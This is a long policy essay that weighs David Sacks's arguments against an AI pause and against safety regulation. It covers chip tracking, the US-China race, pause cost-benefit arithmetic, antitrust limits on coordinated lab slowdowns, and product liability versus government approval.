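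Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late-2025 essay by Alexander, says that AI safety advocates want chips to carry tags that let governments track the chips' location and use. Alexander thinks the tags would be a key technology for monitoring an international pause, and they would help catch smugglers in the meantime. But they would not cover chips that China has already stockpiled or smuggled, or chips it makes itself unless it agreed to tag them. Inspectors would probably have to enter data centers in both countries, including some that do secret military work. The tags also couldn't detect a researcher who finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips.

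Nobody can verify a pause today, as Anthropic admitted when it made its conditional offer in June. But verification wouldn't have to be perfect, as long as inspectors caught a violation before it used up America's lead. A seven-month lead would survive six months of undetected Chinese cheating even at full speed, provided that America could restart immediately, and a secret program that had to avoid large data centers would probably be much slower. The margin would disappear if a rapid take-off could happen within those months, but Sacks can't easily raise this objection because he thinks the evidence is against one.

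### The question for Bill Gates

On 27 September Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI was "certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths". He wanted Congress to pass binding laws instead of relying on the industry to regulate itself. *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim* (Terzo, 2026) reported that Sacks reposted two clips in reply on 1 October. The first attributes the line "There are no facts or evidence to justify these types of numbers" to Sacks. In the second, the speaker asks how Gates would stop Chinese models from developing the same capabilities.

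The first reply is fair but limited. In the remarks Terzo quotes, Gates named an enormous number of deaths but did not say how they would happen or how likely they were. A billion deaths would also be a catastrophe but not extinction.

The second reply is a good question about any American law, but it is in tension with the first. If Chinese models are about to become able to kill a billion people and nobody can prevent it, the danger is greater than Gates suggested. The question shows at most that American law can't remove the risk. Such a law might still reduce it, because the most capable models are American and will probably be the first to reach any dangerous level. Gates was asking for legislation, and Terzo does not report that he wanted a pause.

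Other critics reject the idea that either country can win. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the two countries' race risked driving humanity "off a cliff". If whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it, it hardly matters which country that is. This argument is decisive if loss of control is likely, but Sacks doesn't think it is, so the argument has almost no force for him. He could add that the winner would matter even if the danger were considerable, because an American lab would be more careful than a Chinese one, though a lab only a few months ahead of its rival has little time to be careful.

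### Safety rules, chip sales and the race

Alexander's essay on the race compares the cost of safety rules with the effect of selling chips. He estimated that America had ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he thought put it one to two years ahead. The safety laws under discussion in 2025 mostly required companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. From conversations with people at AI labs, he estimated that these laws would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and that the next round might add another 1 percent. Together they would reduce America's advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If the lead in time grows with the logarithm of that advantage, as his figures suggest, America would lose three to six days.

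Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that the direct cost is the wrong measure. Facebook's lawyers are about 2.5 percent of its staff, but they slow the company by much more than that because everyone else has to wait for them. This seems right about large organizations in general, though the essay gives no figure for AI labs. Even if the true cost were ten times Alexander's estimate, the same calculation would give a delay of one to two months. Sacks thinks every month counts, so he would care about that delay, but it would not lose the race by itself.

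Alexander's estimate that America leads by one to two years now looks too generous, given Epoch AI's average of seven months. He also assumed that China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and would be content to follow America closely and put AI to use faster. Strange Loop Canon doubts that this attitude will last, because Beijing can redirect money very quickly and the head of DeepSeek already believes in superintelligence. Most importantly, Alexander's calculation covers only disclosure and testing, not a year-long pause by America alone, which could shorten that lead by up to a year.

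Chip sales could shrink America's lead by about as much. Alexander uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling would reduce that to ten times, and the direct sales Nvidia wanted would reduce it to about two. By the same rough conversion from computing power to time, a fall from ten to two would eventually shorten America's lead by about eight to 17 months. The full effect would take a while because the projections cover only newly added chips. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell one of its more advanced chips, the H200, to approved customers in China.

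Alexander accuses Sacks of warning about losing to China while helping to dismantle the controls that keep China behind. As evidence, he quotes a milder New York Times report that Sacks disliked a Biden rule on chip sales around the world and questioned whether selling AI chips abroad was bad for America. Selling chips abroad doesn't necessarily mean selling them to China, and a data center in an allied country can strengthen America's position. But Alexander notes that Chinese companies have obtained many of their American chips through third countries, so looser rules elsewhere can help China too.

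Sacks answers that American technology should be the standard for the whole world. He told Axios in July that America would win with Trump's "pro-innovation, pro-infrastructure, pro-energy and pro-export vision", which fits what he told Hewitt about locking in other countries. The usual argument for selling chips to China itself is that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia and take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. Alexander thinks this is naive, because China has spent decades buying foreign technology, copying it and then replacing it. Neither he nor Sacks seems to mention that exports could make a future pause easier to verify, because American companies can put tracking tags on their chips.

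Selling chips makes sense in a race for customers, but much less in a race for the most powerful AI. Chip controls are one of the few ways America can slow Chinese AI development, so they are part of the answer to the question in the clip that Sacks reposted. And if the race is for customers worldwide, a short lead at the frontier matters less than he implies. Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody "won" electricity in a way that gave them lasting power over everyone else. K3 worried American companies partly because it was about 40 percent cheaper than Opus 4.8 and customers could run it themselves. During a pause in training, American labs could still compete by cutting prices or publishing the weights of models they already have.

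## What a pause would cost and who would enforce it

Sacks would object to a full pause even if China agreed to stop and inspectors could confirm that it had. People would have to wait longer for any benefits of better AI, and governments would gain a degree of control over computing that he expects them to abuse.

### Growth

At Davos in January 2026, Sacks called the West's pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury", as Bove reported. In May he wrote on X that AI had accounted for 75 percent of American GDP growth in the first quarter, so he thought stopping it would amount to halting the economy.

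Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, compared Sacks's number with the official figures. The economy grew by 2 percent that quarter, and business spending on computing equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points, or about three quarters. Sacks's number would be right if all of that spending were for AI, but it also includes drug companies' research and ordinary office laptops. GDP also excludes imports, and American companies buy many of their chips and servers abroad, so AI's net contribution was probably much smaller.

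Even if the figure is right, the economy would have grown by about half a percent without AI, which is close to stagnation but not a halt. A pause on training also wouldn't end all the investment, because companies would still need data centers to run their existing models.

Investors might still panic. When the White House delayed new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called this "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Those delays were much milder than a full pause, and much of the money going into data centers comes from people who expect better models, so a pause could cause a recession. That would be a serious cost, but governments have accepted recessions to save lives before, most recently in 2020, so the risk of one doesn't by itself rule out a pause.

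GDP is also a poor measure of what people would lose. It counts a data center when a company builds it, whether or not the models inside help to cure a disease. The better argument for Sacks's side is that a pause could delay such cures.

### How much risk a pause would have to remove

To illustrate with a calculation that Sacks has not made himself, suppose that better AI would eventually prevent 6 million deaths a year, roughly a tenth of all deaths worldwide, through new drugs, earlier diagnosis and safer roads. If a one-year pause delays all of this by a year, 6 million people die who would otherwise have lived.

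About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Six million divided by 8.2 billion is about 0.0007, so the pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points, or one chance in 1,400. The table shows the result if the pause changes the risk by other amounts.

| Effect of the pause on the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved from extinction | Net result after the 6 million deaths from delay |
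|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 percentage point | 82 million | 76 million lives gained |
| Falls by 0.1 points | 8.2 million | 2.2 million lives gained |
| Falls by 0.01 points | 0.8 million | 5.2 million lives lost |
| No change | None | 6 million lives lost |
| Rises by 0.1 points | Minus 8.2 million | 14.2 million lives lost |

The break-even point is low compared with the risk estimates of people who worry about AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Trump dismisses AI extinction fears as lab staff urge a slowdown*). If he is right, a pause would break even by removing less than one part in 130 of that risk. If the risk is 1 percent, a pause would have to remove about a fourteenth of it. A pause that removed all of the risk would be a mistake at this cost only if the risk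 were below 0.07 percent, and Sacks has never said that it is that small.

The figure of 6 million is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even if better AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths in a year, the break-even point would be only about 0.7 percentage points. The loss would also be smaller than the calculation assumes, because doctors and researchers could keep finding new uses for existing models during the pause.

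Sacks would do better to argue that a pause wouldn't reduce the risk. A year's delay makes AI safer only if people use the year to learn how to control it. If they learn nothing, the same danger arrives a year later, and 6 million people will have died for no benefit.

A pause might even increase the danger. Chips and new ideas would pile up while nobody was allowed to train with them, and when the pause ended a company could jump to a far more capable model without the small failures from which engineers learn what to fix. The lead might also pass to less careful developers. Someone might think a pause has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.2 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The average reduction would then be only 0.04 points, which is below the break-even point, so that person would be right to oppose a pause even while believing it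 would probably help.

Counting future generations greatly lowers the break-even point. Suppose that, if humanity survives, a thousand times as many people will live in the future as are alive now. The harm from delay hardly grows, because people born in later centuries get the same medicines either way. But the break-even point falls below one chance in a million, so a pause that raised the risk of extinction by even that much would do more harm through extinction than through delay. For anyone who gives future people full weight, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether a pause makes extinction more or less likely.

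### Whether AI is a special case

Other defenders of fast development go further than Sacks. They argue that if AI comes to do most of the world's research and much of its work, pausing it would mean pausing almost all progress, even though supporters of a pause often say they like technology in general and are making a single exception for AI. Suspending just electricity in 1880 would likewise have blocked most of what people invented over the following century.

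One reply is that growth would speed up even if AI got no smarter, because companies would spend years putting existing models into robots and factories. Whether that happens depends on how governments enforce the pause. If they restrict the supply of chips, robotics will slow too, since engineers train robots partly in simulations that use a lot of computing.

These defenders also deny that AI's risks are unique. Farming peoples wiped out many societies of hunter-gatherers, who lost everything that mattered to them, yet hardly anyone today regrets agriculture. They argue that a future full of digital minds could likewise be worth having, even with few or no humans.

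This argument is that extinction would be less bad, not that it is less likely, and few voters would accept it. It also assumes that the digital minds would have experiences worth caring about, which nobody knows. The hunter-gatherers would have had good reason to stop the farmers if they could. Sacks seems unlikely to use the argument, since he meant it as a warning when he called artificial general intelligence a potential successor species.

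Sacks's case against a pause is more persuasive when limited to harms that can be corrected after they happen. People made cars, aircraft and electrical wiring much safer by studying accidents and correcting the causes, without first halting the technology for a year. Most of the harms that AI is likely to do in the near future, such as fraud, hacking and bad medical advice, can be corrected the same way. The method fails only for an accident that leaves nobody to correct the cause, so this argument supports Sacks on most AI policy but doesn't rebut the concern about extinction.

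### "Orwellian" AI

In an interview that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz posted on 3 November 2025, Sacks returned to his fear of governments controlling people through AI. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* (2025) gives the supporting argument that state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" push developers to build political ideas into their models, which then give people distorted information. On this view, the remedy is open-source AI and a single federal standard. It also gives the reply that requiring models to be "ideologically neutral", as the administration wanted for the federal government, is top-down control as well. This reply seems right, because somebody in government then has to decide what is neutral.

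In May 2026, Sacks extended this argument from what models say to safety rules, after Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Pope wanted politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Sacks praised his concern for human dignity but asked what would stop governments from using sweeping powers granted "in the name of safety" to censor and spy on their citizens. He called this "the real alignment problem", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group that agrees with him.

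On 5 June Sacks wrote about a bill by Bernie Sanders that would give the government half of each large AI company. He blamed the companies' chief executives for the idea's popularity, because they had advertised AI's enormous risks without explaining its benefits. He wrote that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). But he opposed it because he thought nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. He warned that a central government AI could rewrite history, watch Americans on a mass scale and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He wrote that America would not really have won the race if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

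Ma adds that Trump spoke warmly the same day about giving the public a share in the companies, and that Sam Altman had first suggested the idea to him in early 2025. So the fusion Sacks feared had supporters in his own party and in the industry, and their arguments for it were not based on extinction risk.

Sacks does not trust every company with this power either. In 2026 he warned that Anthropic could become the most powerful monopoly in history. In August 2025 he had welcomed the competition between AI companies. If he now thinks one of them could pull so far ahead of the others, he has moved some way toward the take-off scenario he called wrong. His warning also gives him a reason to want some government power, since it is hard to see who else could restrain such a monopoly. A pause might even help, because rivals could catch up with the leader's best model while nobody was allowed to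 build a better one.

### What the state would have to watch

The danger of enforcement depends on what officials would need to see. Only a few companies own data centers large enough to train a frontier model. To enforce a short pause, a government would need a list of those sites, the right to inspect them and penalties for training above a set limit. It wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations with a chatbot or decide how a model describes historical events. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and banks closely without controlling what citizens read.

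A long pause would be much harder to keep within these bounds. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips, so a fixed limit on computing would allow more capable models every year. The government would have to keep lowering the limit and extend its inspections from a few giant sites to universities, startups and perhaps eventually people's homes. Sacks's objection is therefore fairly weak against a six-month pause and strong against a permanent ban on superintelligence.

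Governments might also exempt themselves. If the armed forces and intelligence agencies kept training models after everyone else stopped, the state would own the only advanced AI in the country, which is close to what Sacks described in June. Anyone who wants a pause and shares his fear of the state would have to insist that the pause cover government laboratories and that someone outside the government be able to check them.

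Gary Marcus thought Sacks's question to the Pope deserved an answer, but that Sacks had the solution "exactly backwards". Marcus suggested that unelected private companies can already censor, surveil and control citizens. According to The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots*, Leo's encyclical also seeks to free technology from "monopolistic control" and rejects the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. Unchecked development could concentrate power too, by leaving everyone dependent on systems controlled by a handful of firms whose chief executives voters can't remove.

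Marcus also complained that the government was punishing companies that wouldn't help it with surveillance. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain and barred it from government contracts. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, they did this because Anthropic would not let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Christopher Hale, a commentator on the papacy, told PBS that the Pope had found the company's stand courageous.

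This is good evidence for Sacks's view that governments will try to misuse AI. But he was working for the government in question, and it pressured Anthropic without a pause or a safety law, so opposing safety rules would not have prevented the pressure. A pause might have helped a little, because more capable models are also useful to a state that wants to watch everybody.

### How far American policy followed him

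For most of 2025 the Trump administration did what Sacks wanted, partly because he had helped write the policy. The 28-page AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster development and rapid data center construction. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts promoted it at an event where they interviewed Vice President JD Vance and Jensen Huang (Fortune, 2025). In December an executive order weakened state AI laws, on the grounds that companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". In *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), the Revolving Door Project accuses Sacks, an AI investor, of steering policy to benefit the industry.

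Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at hacking, strained the policy. In May 2026 the White House considered an executive order to review frontier models for 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, lists Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among the main lobbyists against the order. Trump postponed signing it on 21 May. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, writes that Sacks and industry leaders called three months an eternity in frontier AI, and that Trump then weakened the plan.

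Sacks lost the next dispute later in June, when the White House made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Sacks recalled that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and wrote that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". The investors and executives who spoke to Axios mostly disliked how the government had intervened, rather than the intervention itself. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build with "a moving target".

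The episode is evidence against the idea that fewer rules mean less government power. Without a settled standard, the companies had to satisfy whichever officials were dealing with them. A law specifying which models the government could delay, on what evidence and for how long might have given those officials less power than they used without one.

By September, Trump was dismissing the danger more completely than Sacks ever had. Asked on 10 September whether he was concerned about AI causing human extinction, he said "No, I don't have any", and that his worry was losing to China, Constantin reported. Four days later he phoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, and told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax". He also called data centers "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years", a cruder version of Sacks's argument about growth, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats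 hoax'*.

Huang was more careful. Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* that Huang praised Jacob Coxon's "great courage" and said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. This is much closer to Sacks's position, which allows for some risk and leaves the decision to the companies.

Basu writes that people inside the labs feared warnings about catastrophe would start to look like anti-Trump politics. Marcus has argued that people on the left and the right share the concern, and that the insult "doomerism" doesn't answer it. He is right that the concern crosses party lines. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted limits on data centers, and Kahn found that much of Trump's own movement favored regulating AI. But most of this concern is about jobs, electricity bills and children, so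 it is weak evidence of how many people fear extinction.

According to Basu, Sacks also endorsed a campaign operation of more than $100 million in the 2026 midterm elections, meant to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules.

A full pause is still a long way off. Democrats disagree even about a freeze on new data centers, because some worry about China as much as Sacks does. Trump can also veto any bill until January 2029, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

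## Whether the labs can slow down on their own

Since Congress is unlikely to impose a pause soon, any slowdown in the next few years will probably have to come from the AI companies themselves. Sacks thinks they can slow down without special help from the government.

### "Agree not to build it"

Sacks answered Amodei and Altman on X within a day or so of their calls for pacing. According to Constantin, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, because they are the frontier. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence "is for you to agree not to ...".

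In the rest of the post, Sacks said the companies should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability. He also denied that METR was independent.

He made a similar case in an interview that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarized in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*. He called the frontier a duopoly, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead in market share, revenue growth and model ability. He considered it a company's basic duty to make its products safe and predictable, and saw no reason there to ask for exemptions from antitrust law or liability. He thought the companies were using safety to bargain with the government.

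This is consistent with his opposition to a full pause, because he objects to compulsion and to the conditions that companies attach, not to a company's own choice to slow down. Axios reported that in July he had praised "permissionless innovation" and said that America could address risks "in a targeted way". A company that delays its own model needs nobody's permission and forces nobody else to stop. If its fears prove groundless, its shareholders pay most of the cost.

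Sacks somewhat exaggerated what Amodei had asked for. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. In a line that The Patriot Post quotes, he added that for antitrust reasons it would help for the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". Government mediation is a much smaller step than suspending antitrust law. But Amodei also wants companies to agree to limit the rate of progress, and mediation might not be enough to make that legal.

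### Two labs that can slow down or race

Axios compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose there are only two labs, A and B, and each must choose between slowing down and racing. The table gives invented scores for how good each result would be for each lab.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 0, B scores 5 |
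| Lab A races | A scores 5, B scores 0 | A scores 1, B scores 1 |

If both labs slow down, they share the market and have time to make their models safe. If both race, they still share the market, but they spend more and have more accidents. A lab that races while the other slows down takes most of the customers.

Lab A can reason that it does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows down, racing gives A 5 instead of 3, and if B races, racing gives A 1 instead of 0. B can reason the same way, so they both race and score 1, although both would prefer to slow down and score 3. Promising each other to slow down doesn't help, because each lab would still gain by breaking its promise. They would need a penalty that outweighs that gain, such as one in a contract that a court would enforce.

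These scores leave out extinction, which would kill the winner too. Suppose a race has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, whether one lab races or both do. Suppose also that the people running the labs score extinction at −95, 100 points worse than winning. A lab that races alone then has an 80 percent chance of scoring 5 and a 20 percent chance of scoring −95, for an average of −15. The other averages are calculated the same way.

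| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores −19, B scores −15 |
| Lab A races | A scores −15, B scores −19 | A scores −18.2, B scores −18.2 |

A now does far better by slowing down if B does too, but still does slightly better by racing if B races, because the danger exists anyway and A may as well compete for customers. Each lab's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. A promise to slow down now helps a lot, since neither lab gains by breaking it as long as the other keeps it. The labs mainly need a way to check on each other.

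With these scores, racing against a lab that has slowed down stops being worthwhile once racing has more than a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, which is far below the 20 percent in this example. If a second racer adds to the danger, slowing down can be the better choice whatever the other lab does. Raising the risk from 20 to 21 percent would be enough.

Sacks's advice works best if the warnings are right. If the heads of the labs believe that a race could easily kill them, they can agree not to build superintelligence and have good reason to keep their word. If they think the risk is as small as Sacks seems to, they face the ordinary dilemma, in which an agreement without penalties fails. Sacks could reply that racing does little harm if the risk is that small, but the botnet that Amodei fears in the near term would be well worth preventing even though nobody expects it to end humanity.

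Felstead suggests that people who say they are frightened may keep building because each lab believes it is more careful than its competitors. A lab that thinks the world will be safer if it wins will race even if it considers the race very dangerous. Every lab can believe it is the most careful, but at most one can be right.

The critics' claim that no lab can slow down alone is also too strong. It assumes that a lab does worse by slowing down alone than by joining the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this might be false. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. If a good reputation raised the slower lab's score in the ordinary dilemma from 0 to 2, the lab would do better by slowing down than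 by racing, which scores 1. Amodei gives no figures and is defending his own company's strategy, so this is weak evidence. But a score of 0 represents a lab that has lost most of its customers, and a delay of a few weeks would do much less damage.

### When an agreement becomes a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering any justification because those kinds are so likely to be harmful. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to restrict output. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, people will pay more for each loaf, and the bakers can't defend the agreement by arguing that people were eating too much bread. If two AI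 companies agree to delay their next models, their customers have to wait longer for something better, and the companies have less reason to cut the prices of their current models.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops working on it, other developers stop working on similar models, and they all resume once they have made the work safe. How risky this is under antitrust law depends on what makes the companies stop:

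- **Public pressure alone.** Each lab decides for itself. This raises little concern because there is no agreement.
- **A contract between the labs.** They promise each other to stop. A court could well condemn this automatically as a restriction of output.
- **A shared auditor.** Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one lab's model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
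- **A law.** Labs that stop because a statute or regulation requires it do not violate antitrust law.

The labs could not count on safety as an antitrust defense. In his June article, Felstead writes that an association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. He also points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

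Sacks is therefore wrong to call the antitrust problem a pretense. Even if the Trump administration promised to leave the companies alone, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and a company that lost might have to pay triple damages. But Felstead doesn't claim that the labs would certainly lose. When courts have little experience with a type of arrangement, they sometimes weigh its benefits against its harms, and they might do so for an AI pause.

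Sacks's own advice has the same problem. Taken literally, it would have two competitors "agree not to build" a product, which is the kind of agreement Section 1 is meant to prevent. They could violate Section 1 without signing anything, because the Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes treats the agreement itself as the offense. It might not help that neither company sells superintelligence yet, since Felstead counts limits on developing a product as restrictions of output.

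Sacks may have meant only that each company should make its own decision. That is legal, and courts have refused to treat similar behavior by competitors as an antitrust violation when there is no agreement behind it. But separate decisions don't solve the labs' usual dilemma, in which each wants to slow down only if it can rely on the others to do the same. Separate decisions can also be hard to distinguish from an agreement in practice. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so. If OpenAI publicly accepted, a plaintiff could argue that the two companies had made a deal.

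His worry about a cartel is still reasonable. Dean Ball of OpenAI also regards coordinated slowdowns as anticompetitive. They are, in the sense that companies that slow down together compete less, though the added safety might be worth it. Karpf, who would prefer not to let the industry police itself, observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race. The leader has the most to gain from an agreement that keeps every company where it is.

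Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, doesn't want to give AI companies a general exemption either, and proposes narrower solutions. One federal law already treats joint research more leniently but excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could change it to allow restrictions that address a specific danger, with a time limit and a review. Federal agencies could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into doing so.

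Labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. This ought to appeal to Sacks, because the procedure already exists and doesn't require suspending any law. The labs would learn how the department sees their plan, although a favorable answer would not stop a state or a customer from suing.

### Anthropic's six weeks

OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down on their own at least once. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). That pause was a response to an emergency, while Anthropic's delay in November was closer to what Sacks had recommended.

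On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph announcing the delay. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety-related work. Customers could keep using all the current models.

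Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. This wait could eventually matter more than the six-week delay. If each generation of models takes 90 days to build the next, adding 14 days makes the cycle about 16 percent longer. If AI shortens the work to 14 days, the same wait doubles the cycle. So the rule would have little effect now but would slow a rapid take-off considerably, if Anthropic kept to it when its rivals were moving that fast.

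Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But the delay covers only pretraining, and Anthropic did not say it would stop improving its existing models. Outsiders also can't easily tell how firm the November date was, since large projects often start late for ordinary reasons. Moving the researchers is a clearer sacrifice. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley cited it as one of several sacrifices that made the announcement more than a delay.

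Anthropic could also afford to wait because it had raised $81 billion from its initial public offering 11 days earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A smaller lab that needed a new model to attract its next investors might not have been able to wait.

The six-week delay supports Sacks's case because it is good evidence that a leading lab can slow down a little without an antitrust waiver, an approval regime or a promise from its rivals. It is much weaker evidence that labs can slow down enough, since in September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to work on alignment.

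Amodei doesn't seem to think that voluntary steps will be enough. In the same essay he proposed laws that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Ortutay, he also wanted to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve as well. This amounts to an approval regime and could halt training for a while, although Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic can make only its own models safer by waiting, and it has just as much reason to fear what a less careful rival might build. It would therefore still have a reason to want a law if Sacks objected that a company able to restrain itself doesn't need one.

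### Whether the others would follow

Gangwar reports that Anthropic wants other companies to delay their models too. Mowshowitz says OpenAI also wants to pace development, but neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a matching delay by 5 December. Five days is too short to conclude much. If neither has slowed down by the time Anthropic starts training in January, the critics will have a better case that one lab's restraint doesn't lead others to follow.

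The government has encouraged some voluntary measures. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Evaluators could help labs trust each other by confirming that a company that says it has slowed down really has, but they can't make a company slow down.

Sacks's reply depends heavily on his claim that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier. In August 2025 he counted five American companies at the frontier, and Google's best models were still close to the leaders' in December 2026. If Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped while Google was three months behind and kept going, Google would catch up in three months and then take the lead. After that, the two companies could no longer prevent superintelligence by holding back their own work.

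Google's position is unclear. Some of its employees signed the July letter, but the company does not appear to have publicly committed to slowing down. Nvidia sells chips to companies throughout the industry, so it profits from the race whoever wins. Jensen Huang accepts that AI companies may choose to pause, but Nvidia does not seem to have proposed slowing its own sales to help them.

Meta would probably be the hardest to persuade. On the day the employees published their letter, Mark Zuckerberg argued for making "personal superintelligence" broadly available to guard against a few companies and governments controlling the future, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, both labs would rather slow down together than race. Someone who thinks spreading superintelligence makes people safer doesn't share that preference, so a promise from Anthropic and OpenAI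 to slow down would give Zuckerberg no reason to join them.

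## Product liability instead of government approval

Sacks believes that the threat of lawsuits and lost customers will keep a lab careful, even if it ignores every call to slow down. Product liability law makes companies pay for harm their products cause, which gives a lab a reason to test a model before selling it. The lab will also lose customers if it doesn't. On this view, no agency needs to approve models first.

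In his September post, which Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes, Sacks told the labs to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". He then told Bloomberg that he agreed with Lina Khan, a well-known critic of big technology companies who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. According to ifeng's account of the interview, Khan had written that large AI companies are liable for their models and could face civil or even criminal cases if they release unsafe technology.

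Sacks supports some measures besides liability. In the same interview, he called standards for transparency and audits a good idea, as long as the auditors have no ties to the AI companies. But he rejects a requirement to get government approval.

### The "DMV for AI"

The dispute over government approval became heated in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*. Baker said several people had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Amodei defended the company's approach to regulation in a long post on X. Sacks replied that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI". Kahn reports that he predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a handicap against China. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he himself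 thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

On 21 August he extended the complaint to industry self-regulation, calling it a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks expected voluntary standards and tests to become compulsory and to put open-weight models at a disadvantage. FINRA is a good example, because nearly every American brokerage that deals with the public has to join it. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) adds that he thought such a body would protect established companies from competition.

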